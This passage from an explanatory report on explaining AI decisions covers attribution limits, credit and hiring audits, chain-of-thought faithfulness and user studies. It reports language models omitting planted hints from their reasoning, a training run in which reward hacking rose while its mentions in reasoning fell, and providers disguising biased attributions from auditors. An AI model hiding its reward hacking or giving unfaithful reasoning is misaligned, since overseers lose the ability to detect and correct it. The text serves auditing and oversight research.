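### What an attribution can't reveal

Even a correct attribution may not answer a reader's question. Suppose a model estimates risk from debt alone, and the attribution compares an applicant who owes $9,000 with someone who owes $1,000. Their risks are 45% and 10%, so the attribution assigns the 35-point difference to debt. In one version of the model, risk rises steadily between the two amounts. In another, it climbs to 60% at $7,000 and then falls back to 45% at $9,000. Paying off $500 would lower the applicant's risk to about 43% in the first version and raise it to about 49% in the second. The attribution is 35 points in both, so she can't tell from it whether the payment would help.

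Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general theorem about this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that have two properties, completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Completeness means that the inputs' shares add up to the difference between the output and its average for the comparison group. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share is what it would get if its effect were the whole model.

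The theorem also assumes that the input varies continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the comparison group have values outside the range in question. The type of model must be flexible enough to behave in either of two ways within that range, and to vary outside it so that the attribution is the same in both cases. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement.

Under these conditions, suppose someone must decide from the attribution alone whether risk rises or falls with debt near the applicant's own level. Her chance of being right about the rising model that is hardest for her, plus her chance of being right about the falling model that is hardest for her, can't exceed 100%. She could reach the same total by tossing a coin. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to an input at all.

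This result covers the worst case, and real models might be easier. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions showed which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether they showed if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images. These findings are compatible with the credit study in which SHAP beat LIME, because that study tested differences from approved applicants rather than small changes near one case.

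The theorem leaves several things standing:

- Shapley values still correctly divide the gap to a stated comparison applicant according to Shapley's rule. The mistake is to read them as advice.
- For linear models, the common methods recover the model's behavior exactly.
- Gradients reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change, if the model is smooth at that point.
- If the lender builds the model so that risk can never fall as debt rises, the second version above can't exist. The direction is then known in advance, though the size of the effect isn't.

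An auditor can also skip the attribution and run the model on nearby values. Suppose she wants to know if changing one input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials detect such an effect with a probability of 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials give about 92%. Testing ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90%, which is still practical for most credit models. The formula doesn't apply to models made of decision trees, because their output can jump, but the auditor can test the values on either side of each split instead.

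### When the explainer is the party being checked

A lender that gives false reasons may have made an honest mistake, but it may also have something to hide. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider the second case in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want explanations that expose errors, whereas a bank that has refused a loan would rather give an explanation that nobody can contest.

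They describe four choices that let the bank influence its explanations without lying outright: the explanation method, the method's settings, the model itself and the comparison data. In experiments on a dataset of German borrowers with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could give quite different explanations for the same prediction depending on the model. A bank could therefore try several equally accurate models and keep the one whose explanations suited it best.

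Bordt and colleagues cite research showing that a provider can deliberately make a biased model's attributions look unbiased. Broadly, this works because many attribution methods run the model on unrealistic inputs, where its behavior affects the explanation but no real decision. An auditor who looked only at the attributions could therefore clear a model that discriminates.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanations can't serve their legal purpose when the parties' interests conflict. They argue that a complex model's decision has no single true reason, so an examiner has no correct answer to check the bank's explanation against. If she can run the model, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing error rates for men and women.

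That advice is sound for finding discrimination, but it goes too far if it means that an examiner's access to the model makes explanations useless. The refused applicant can't run the model, so she still needs a letter that tells her what to correct or contest. The examiner can use that access to check the letter, and can identify false reasons even when there is no unique true one. A letter that names an input the model never uses is false about the model, even though some attribution methods would support it.

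A rule can remove much of the bank's freedom by fixing the method, settings and comparison group before any decisions are made, as the previous section suggested. The bank would then be free to choose only the model. The rule could also require the bank to record every model it seriously considered and why it rejected the others, so that a supervisor can see whether convenient explanations influenced the choice.

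An auditor can detect falsely reported reasons by recalculating them with her own software from the stored model, the application and the comparison group. She also needs evidence that she has the right model, so she should rerun past applications that she picks herself and compare the scores with the bank's logs. But if the bank built the model so that the explanation method produces misleading reasons, she will reproduce those same reasons. To detect this, she has to change inputs in realistic applications and check whether the decisions respond as the reasons imply. She needs access to the model for this, or at least the ability to submit unlimited test applications.

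### Scoring methods against the AI Act

An inspector might hope to avoid this by approving certain explanation methods in advance. Sovrano and colleagues took a step towards this by scoring ten methods against articles of the AI Act. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as naming no irrelevant inputs, missing no relevant ones, stability, resistance to manipulation and brevity. They then judged which properties each article requires, and gave mandatory ones a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partial ones 0.5.

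The properties fall into three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The score for a category is

sum of (weight × rating / 5) / sum of weights

and the overall score is the average of the categories that the article requires. A method scores zero if it is the wrong kind for the article, for example if it explains only single decisions and the article requires documentation of the whole system.

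For Article 86, the right to an explanation of a decision, SHAP's two faithfulness ratings are both 5, which gives 1.0. Its stability and resistance to manipulation are both rated 4, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8. Its brevity is rated 3, which gives 0.6. The average of these three scores is 0.8, the highest of the ten methods. LIME gets 0.4 by the same calculation.

The runner-up, Anchors, shows a problem with averaging. This method explains a decision with a short if-then rule. It scores 0.68 despite the lowest possible rating for stability, a property the researchers consider mandatory under Article 86, because its top rating for brevity makes up for it. A regulator would presumably reject reasons that change from one run to the next, even if they are short, so a minimum rating for each mandatory property would make more sense than an average.

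The researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the ranking stayed the same. They didn't vary the ratings, which are their own expert judgments and matter more than the weights. SHAP's score of 5 for faithfulness assumes exact values and is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. The researchers warn that the scores don't prove legal compliance. A supplier can use them to decide which methods to try first, but an inspector shouldn't accept a high score in place of tests on the supplier's own model.

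### What an inspector can demand now

An inspector can require the stated reasons to be faithful to the model, as measured by tests she specifies in advance. She could draw 500 recent refusals herself, recompute the reasons for each and require at least 99% to match the notices. She could then test whether the problems named in each notice are enough to cause a refusal and whether correcting them leads to approval, and require clearly better results than for randomly chosen inputs. If 300 of the 500 notices passed, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate among all refusals would be about 56% to 64%, which wouldn't support a claim of 70%. The report should state which values replaced the deleted inputs, because a different choice could change the result.

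Some errors should count as failures even when the average results are good. A notice is false if it names an input the model doesn't use, or if it lists as a reason for refusal something that lowered the applicant's risk in every realistic comparison. Before a lender adds advice to a notice, such as paying off $500 of debt, it should run the model on that exact change.

The inspector can't demand a guarantee that a notice gives the true reason, because the way a method divides a joint effect is only a convention. She also shouldn't accept a certificate that a tool's explanations are "95% accurate" unless the certificate specifies the model, the test, the changes to the inputs and the comparison group.

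## Explaining what a language model did

Suppose an employer gives a large language model a job advertisement and an applicant's CV and asks for a score from 0 to 100. Everyone who scores at least 70 gets an interview. One applicant scores 64 and asks why. In the tests in the previous section, an auditor could replace inputs such as debt and income with typical values. A CV has no such fields, and nobody can say what a typical value would be for a paragraph about volunteer work. Each sentence can also change the meaning of the others.

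The output is also harder to trace to a single calculation. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. If the model writes 300 words of comment before giving a score of 64, that score depends on hundreds of these calculations. To explain the score, the employer can ask the model, read the model's chain of thought, test which passages of the CV changed the score, or have experts trace the calculation inside the network.

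### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it, "Why did you give this score?" The model will reply with a fluent paragraph, but it produces that paragraph in the same way as any other text. Training typically rewards answers that people rate highly, and does not normally check such explanations against the calculation that led to the score. The reply is therefore a justification of the score, which may or may not describe how the model reached it.

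In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers traced the calculation and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out the last digit using something like a memorized table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model had combined the two results without carrying anything.

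An applicant can still use such an account, because it contains claims about her CV. If one claim is that she has never managed a budget and her CV lists six years of doing so, either the score or the account is based on a mistake, and she can demand a new assessment. But she can't treat the account as evidence of what lowered her score.

### Planting a hint and reading the reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. This text has a better claim to be an explanation than an account written afterwards, because it is part of the input the model uses to generate the answer. But it can leave out factors that affected the answer.

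Researchers test for this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, when C is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint was probably the cause, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The disclosure rate is

switched answers whose reasoning discloses the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option.

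The best-known version of this experiment, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), used six kinds of hint. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a reader can't assume that a longer chain of thought discloses more. In another part of the experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

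Young repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions on academic subjects. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young measured disclosure in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning had depended on the hint, and a separate procedure searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. Young then used a cruder keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user.

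| Model | Disclosed in reasoning (Claude as judge) | Disclosed in reasoning (phrases and panel) | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
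| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

Young suggests that the models suppress in their answers what they recognize in their reasoning. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, not to explain it. But it does show how much a person misses if she sees only the final answer, since with GPT-OSS-120B she would never have learned of the hint.

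The rates also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's experiment and 75% of the time in Young's, where the hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of disclosure. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. Even on identical text, the two judging methods gave Qwen3.5-27B rates of 68% and 99%. A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier states which hints and judge it used.

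Disclosure also depended on the type of hint. With Claude as the judge, the models disclosed a hint 79% of the time when it supposedly came from a stolen answer key, 54% when it was an expert's opinion, and 36% when it was a claim that the model had given this answer before. A note in a hiring file that the director liked a candidate is much more like an expert's opinion than a stolen answer key, so the employer should expect disclosure near the lower end of this range. A larger model wouldn't necessarily help, since Young found almost no relationship between size and disclosure.

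Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on ordinary questions, partly by checking for contradictions. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a different plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments probably did not determine the answer. Models trained to reason did better than others on such tests but still failed some.

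An auditor who can edit the model's reasoning can test whether the answer depends on it. Young describes how earlier researchers cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly from task to task. If the applicant's score stays at 64 when the auditor deletes the reasoning or reverses its conclusion, the reasoning had little effect on the score.

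In the employer's case, therefore, a chain of thought is better evidence that a factor mattered than that it didn't. If a four-year career gap appears there as a reason to doubt the applicant's skills, she has a strong lead that someone can test. If the gap doesn't appear, it may still be the reason she didn't get an interview.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A chain of thought reveals most when the model can't do the task without it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) therefore examined how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. Base models that predict text better were also better at this, and some changes to the network's design improved it further. The paper also measured how well models can control the form of their reasoning text, for instance by avoiding certain words when told to. Reinforcement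 learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can increase that control. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening.

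Scoring a CV is a short task, and a model that can do much harder work without writing anything down hardly needs its reasoning text to reach a score of 64. A rule that relies on this text may therefore become less useful with each new generation of models. For now, the text is still useful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning detected more misbehavior than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was typically more informative.

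### How a rule can make the text less truthful

A regulator might want to forbid certain content in a model's chain of thought, for example by requiring that the reasoning never mention an applicant's age. An accident at Google suggests what such a rule could do. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high training score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

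Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of hacks, there were about four times as many unmentioned hacks at the end as at the start. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

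Such pressure doesn't always do measurable damage. OpenAI also accidentally graded reasoning text and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

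The kind of training pressure may also matter. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without labeling any content as good or bad. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had been made less revealing by other training, and the reasoning became more revealing in all three.

A rule should therefore regulate the decision, not the wording of the model's reasoning. An employer that instructs its model never to mention career gaps may change the reasoning text without changing the scores. If age must not affect the score, the rule should prohibit that effect and require a test for it. The rule could also require the employer to store the reasoning unedited, and the provider to disclose whether it has trained the model to include or avoid particular content in its reasoning.

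The employer may not have the model's full reasoning to store. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return the full reasoning, a summary written by a model, or only a cryptographic signature. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 reasoning models return only summaries, and summarizing can lose further information. A duty to produce the full reasoning must therefore bind the provider, or the employer's contract must require the provider to keep the reasoning and release it to a court.

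### Tracing an answer to its passages

The hint experiments suggest a more direct method. The researchers knew that a hint had mattered because they had also asked the question without it. The employer can likewise remove any passage from the CV, run the model again and compare the scores.

If the output is a text rather than a score, the employer can measure how much less likely that text becomes:

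effect of a passage = log P(text given the full prompt) − log P(text given the prompt without the passage).

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it. Suppose the model writes that the applicant "led a team of twelve", and the probability of that phrase is 0.40 with the full CV, 0.004 without the paragraph on her last job, and 0.38 without her hobbies. Measured by the drop in the natural logarithm of the probability, the job paragraph has an effect of 4.6 and the hobbies 0.05. Not every commercial provider supplies the token probabilities this calculation requires. Without them, the employer would have to run the model many times and count how often the statement appears.

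The same difficulties arise in credit scoring. If the CV mentions the team of twelve twice, the employer must remove both passages together to see an effect. A CV of 40 sentences has about a trillion combinations of deletions, so software can test only a sample of them, and two runs may give different results, as with LIME. Deleting a job also leaves a gap in the applicant's career, which may itself lower the score, so it is usually better to replace the job with a realistic alternative.

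Many systems search a collection of documents, add the most relevant ones to the prompt and cite them in the answer. A log can prove that a document was in the prompt, and a reader can check whether it supports the statement that cites it. Neither check shows that the statement depended on the document. The model generates the citation along with the rest of the answer, so it may have learned the fact in training and then cited a document that happened to fit. Only a deletion test, which removes the document and runs the model again, can distinguish these cases. A citation that supports its statement still helps readers judge whether the statement is true, and a rule for systems that answer factual questions could reasonably require only that citations support their statements.

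Tracing an answer to the documents in a model's training data is much harder. Testing this properly would require retraining the model without each document in turn, so researchers rely on approximations.

### Tracing the calculation inside the network

To find the two paths in the addition example, Lindsey and colleagues used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. It starts from the problem that the units of a neural network, called neurons, are hard to label because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate parts of the first. It has many more units, called features, but only a few are active at a time. Training minimizes

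squared error of the imitation + λ × penalty for active features.

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but the imitation less exact. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers used 30 million features, of which around a hundred are typically active for each token.

Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 also responded to a table of astronomical measurements and to journal citations in which the model had to work out a year. In one citation, replacing this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

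Next, the researchers link the features that are active on one particular prompt. The strength of a link is

activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection to the later one,

and the links into a feature add up to the signal it receives. Two adjustments make this sum exact. The researchers add error terms for whatever the imitation misses, and they hold fixed the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of the text to another. The resulting attribution graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A program removes the weakest parts, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold while losing 20% of the behavior explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, and researchers group the related ones by hand.

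The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the imitation. To test it, researchers change features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made it answer Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a self-account or chain of thought can provide, because the researchers change the supposed cause and observe the effect.

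But the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In a smaller test model, the imitation predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. Because the method holds attention fixed, it shows what information moved through the network but not why. The graph therefore can't show why the model concentrated on an applicant's career gap and not her degree.

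A graph can contain relevant features and still not show why a model gave its answer. In one medical example, a model read about a man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure, which the symptoms had activated, and for acute coronary syndrome, which they had activated only weakly. Asking about chest pain would help a doctor tell the two conditions apart, but the researchers could not determine from the graph whether the model had suggested it for that reason.

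The other obstacle is time. When Anthropic announced the method in March 2025, it estimated that understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person a few hours. If each attempt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, a usable explanation takes 12 hours on average. A CV with a job advertisement is many times longer than those prompts. Software has since made the first steps easier, but interpreting the graphs still takes an expert. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open library that produces such graphs and connects to a website for exploring them.

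In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still classed monitoring a model's internal activity as a research-stage technique, and AISI concluded in December that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. A regulator could ask a provider to attempt a trace after a serious accident, but requiring one for every rejected job application would make no sense.

### What the applicant could prove in court

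Suppose the applicant who scored 64 spent four years at home with her children. She sues, claiming that the model gave her a lower score because of the gap in her employment, and the court orders the employer and the provider to hand over whatever evidence they have. The figures here are invented.

| Evidence | What it contains | What it could support | What it could not support |
|---|---|---|---|
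| The model's account, written after her complaint | "Limited recent experience" | That the employer gave her this reason, which she can compare with her CV | That this reason lowered her score |
| Chain of thought from the day of the decision | A remark that the gap raises doubts about her current skills | That the model's text treated the gap as a weakness before it gave the score | How many points the gap cost her, or that nothing else mattered |
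| Passage test | Average score over 50 runs rises from 64 to 73 when a similar job replaces the gap | That the gap made the difference between refusal and interview | That the employer's use of career gaps is unlawful |
| Internal trace | Suppressing features related to career breaks raises the score to 71 | That the model represented the gap internally and that this affected the score | That the trace found every cause |

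The passage test is the most useful evidence here because it addresses her claim and the employer's expert can repeat it. The chain of thought makes the test more convincing because it records the same reason at the time of the decision. The trace adds little that a judge would need, and few courts could evaluate it without competing experts. If the gap hadn't appeared in the chain of thought, the employer could not use its absence as a defense, since chains of thought so often omit what influenced the model.

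The passage test averages many runs because a language model can give the same CV different scores. The result also depends on what replaces the removed passage. If the expert inserts a prestigious job, the prestige may raise the score, so both sides should agree on the replacement before they see any results.

### Swapping inputs over many applications

The applicant may also suspect that the model treats women worse than men. As with the bank's loan refusals, checking this takes many decisions, but it needs no account of the model's inner workings. The auditor takes 2,000 past applications and makes two versions of each. One has a woman's name and the other a man's, with pronouns and similar details to match, and everything else is the same. She runs both versions through the employer's system with the same instructions and the same cutoff. Suppose she gets the following results:

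| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Both versions get an interview | 500 |
| Neither version gets an interview | 1,380 |
| Only the man's version gets an interview | 80 |
| Only the woman's version gets an interview | 40 |

The men's versions succeed in 580 cases (29%) and the women's in 540 (27%). Some of the 120 changed decisions may be random variation between runs, but that variation should favor neither sex, and 80 of the changes favor men while only 40 favor women. The standard error of the difference is about √(80 + 40) / 2,000, or 0.55 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.1 points. The applicant's sex therefore affects some decisions. The swap test can detect a difference in treatment this small, but the four-fifths rule flags only large differences in outcomes, and this system would easily pass it because 27 divided by 29 is 0.93.

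Swapping names also doesn't reveal the effect of career gaps, because both versions of an application have the same gap. The auditor should run a second test that adds or removes a four-year gap. Suppose a gap reduces the chance of an interview by 14 percentage points for men and women alike, and 30% of female applicants have one but only 6% of men. Gaps alone would then lower women's interview rate by (0.30 − 0.06) × 14, or about 3.4 points, compared with men's. This difference is larger than the effect of the name, and a system that ignored names would still produce it. Whether the difference is lawful depends on whether the employer can justify counting gaps, and testing the model can't establish that.

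The changes must also be consistent. An application with a man's name that mentions a women's football team is unusual, and that alone may affect the score. If the system ranks several applicants in one prompt, their order may also affect the result, so the auditor should keep it the same in both versions and repeat the test with different orders.

Swap tests suit commercial language models because they don't require access to the parameters, the raw reasoning or any trade secret. The auditor needs the employer's instructions to the model, a representative set of applications and permission to run them through the model. A rule can specify all of these, along with the characteristics to swap and the largest acceptable difference. Under the EU's directive on equal treatment of men and women at work (2006/54/EC), if a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination,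 the employer must prove that it didn't discriminate. A clear result from a well-designed swap test could well be such a fact.

An average difference of two points does not prove that this applicant lost her interview because of her sex. The auditor can investigate that by repeatedly running her application in a woman's version and a man's version. If the woman's version reached 70 in 18 of 50 runs and the man's in 33 of 50, chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the result would apply to her case only if the auditor had used the same version of the model that originally scored her, and a commercial provider may have withdrawn it by then.

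## Finding out whether an explanation helps its recipient

The faithfulness tests described earlier compare an explanation with a model. To find out whether the explanation helps, someone has to give it to people and see what they do with it. An auditor can establish that a bank's letter gives the true reasons for a refusal, but the woman who receives it may not notice that one of the debts in her file belongs to someone else.

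### Choosing a task and a comparison

A test has to specify who receives the explanation, in what context and for what goal. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) includes all three in its definition of explainability. The test should also randomly assign people to receive the explanation or not, and count what each group gets right.

| Purpose | Task for participants | What to count |
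|---|---|---|
| Spotting the system's errors | Decide cases with the system's advice, some of it wrong | Correct decisions, separately for right and wrong advice |
| Contesting a decision | Read a refusal letter, sometimes based on a planted mistake | Planted mistakes challenged, and correct entries challenged needlessly |
| Deciding what to change | Choose a change to the application | Applications the model approves after the change |

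Suppose a lender tests two letters on 400 volunteers. Each volunteer reads a summary of an applicant's real finances, then a letter refusing her a loan partly because of a stranger's debt. One version says only that her debts are too high, and the other also lists them. If 35% of the 200 people with the short letter challenge the stranger's debt, and 62% of the 200 with the longer one do, the difference is 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 36. Asking the volunteers whether the letter was clear would be cheaper but less reliable, because people's ratings are a poor guide to how well they do the task.

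### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer law school admission questions. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. In many earlier studies the AI had been far more accurate than people, so people could improve just by accepting its answers. In one such study, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with AI help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

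On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words behind the answer did not change this significantly (88%). On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, it made them more accurate in those cases, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves.

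On the law school questions, 63% of participants who received one kind of handwritten explanation said the AI had helped, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

A simple formula shows how an average can hide this kind of harm:

change in accuracy = a × g − (1 − a) × h

Here a is the share of advice that is right, g is the gain in accuracy when the advice is right, and h is the loss in accuracy when it is wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, and an explanation raises accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right but lowers it by 10 when the AI is wrong, the total change is 1.68 − 1.60, or about 0.1 points. Reporting only the total would hide the 10-point loss in cases where the AI is wrong.

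A test that uses only correct advice has the opposite fault, because the second term disappears. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it has this limitation. An explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice would have done well in that study.

### Readable models and unusual cases

Being able to read a model doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which had two or eight inputs.

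People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than other people did, though they would have done better if they had. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, and people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

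The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People shown a formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where everyone wrote down an estimate before seeing the model.

The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee to price apartments, so loan officers might behave differently. An applicant who recomputes her own score from a points table is also doing a different task from theirs. But a bank that relies on its staff to catch a readable model's errors should have its software flag unusual applications, and have staff record their own view before they see the model's output.

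### Doctors, heat maps and written reasoning

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized study in which 457 hospital clinicians judged why patients had acute respiratory failure. Some saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The researchers deliberately biased some of the predictions.

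| Advice | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Clinicians could see this clue to the bias, but they generally didn't recover from the bad advice. The heat maps' estimated benefit with the biased model was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they might have undone a good part of the damage or made it slightly worse.

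A 2026 review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant. In another, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see explanations from LIME, another method, or counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to differ to get another label. The counterfactual group scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. That is a good reason to test counterfactuals with doctors, although greater trust helps patients only when the system is right.

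The most favorable recent result concerns language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, and by 7.2 points compared with the diagnosis alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

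Some of this gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned and on 15 when it didn't, and one more correct answer can raise the score of a doctor who follows it by as much as five percentage points. Doctors still did better with the reasoning in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But on cases where the format made no difference to whether GPT-4 was right, doctors scored 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect.

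Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, doctors followed the AI 30% of the time with the reasoning and 31% with the short output. With the list, they followed its first suggestion 80% of the time. These percentages are based on a few cases, so a hospital should repeat the test with more cases of wrong advice before it relies on written reasoning as a safeguard.

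The test should also include false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes how researchers shuffled the contributions an AI had assigned to facts about a patient, then showed doctors the shuffled explanations without telling them. If doctors choose equally good doses with real and shuffled explanations, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

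### Whether medicine needs reasons

These experiments bear on a long dispute about whether medical AI has to be explainable. One side would rely on tested performance, as medicine often does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that researchers still don't fully understand how paracetamol works, and that people trust it because of the institutions that test and approve drugs.

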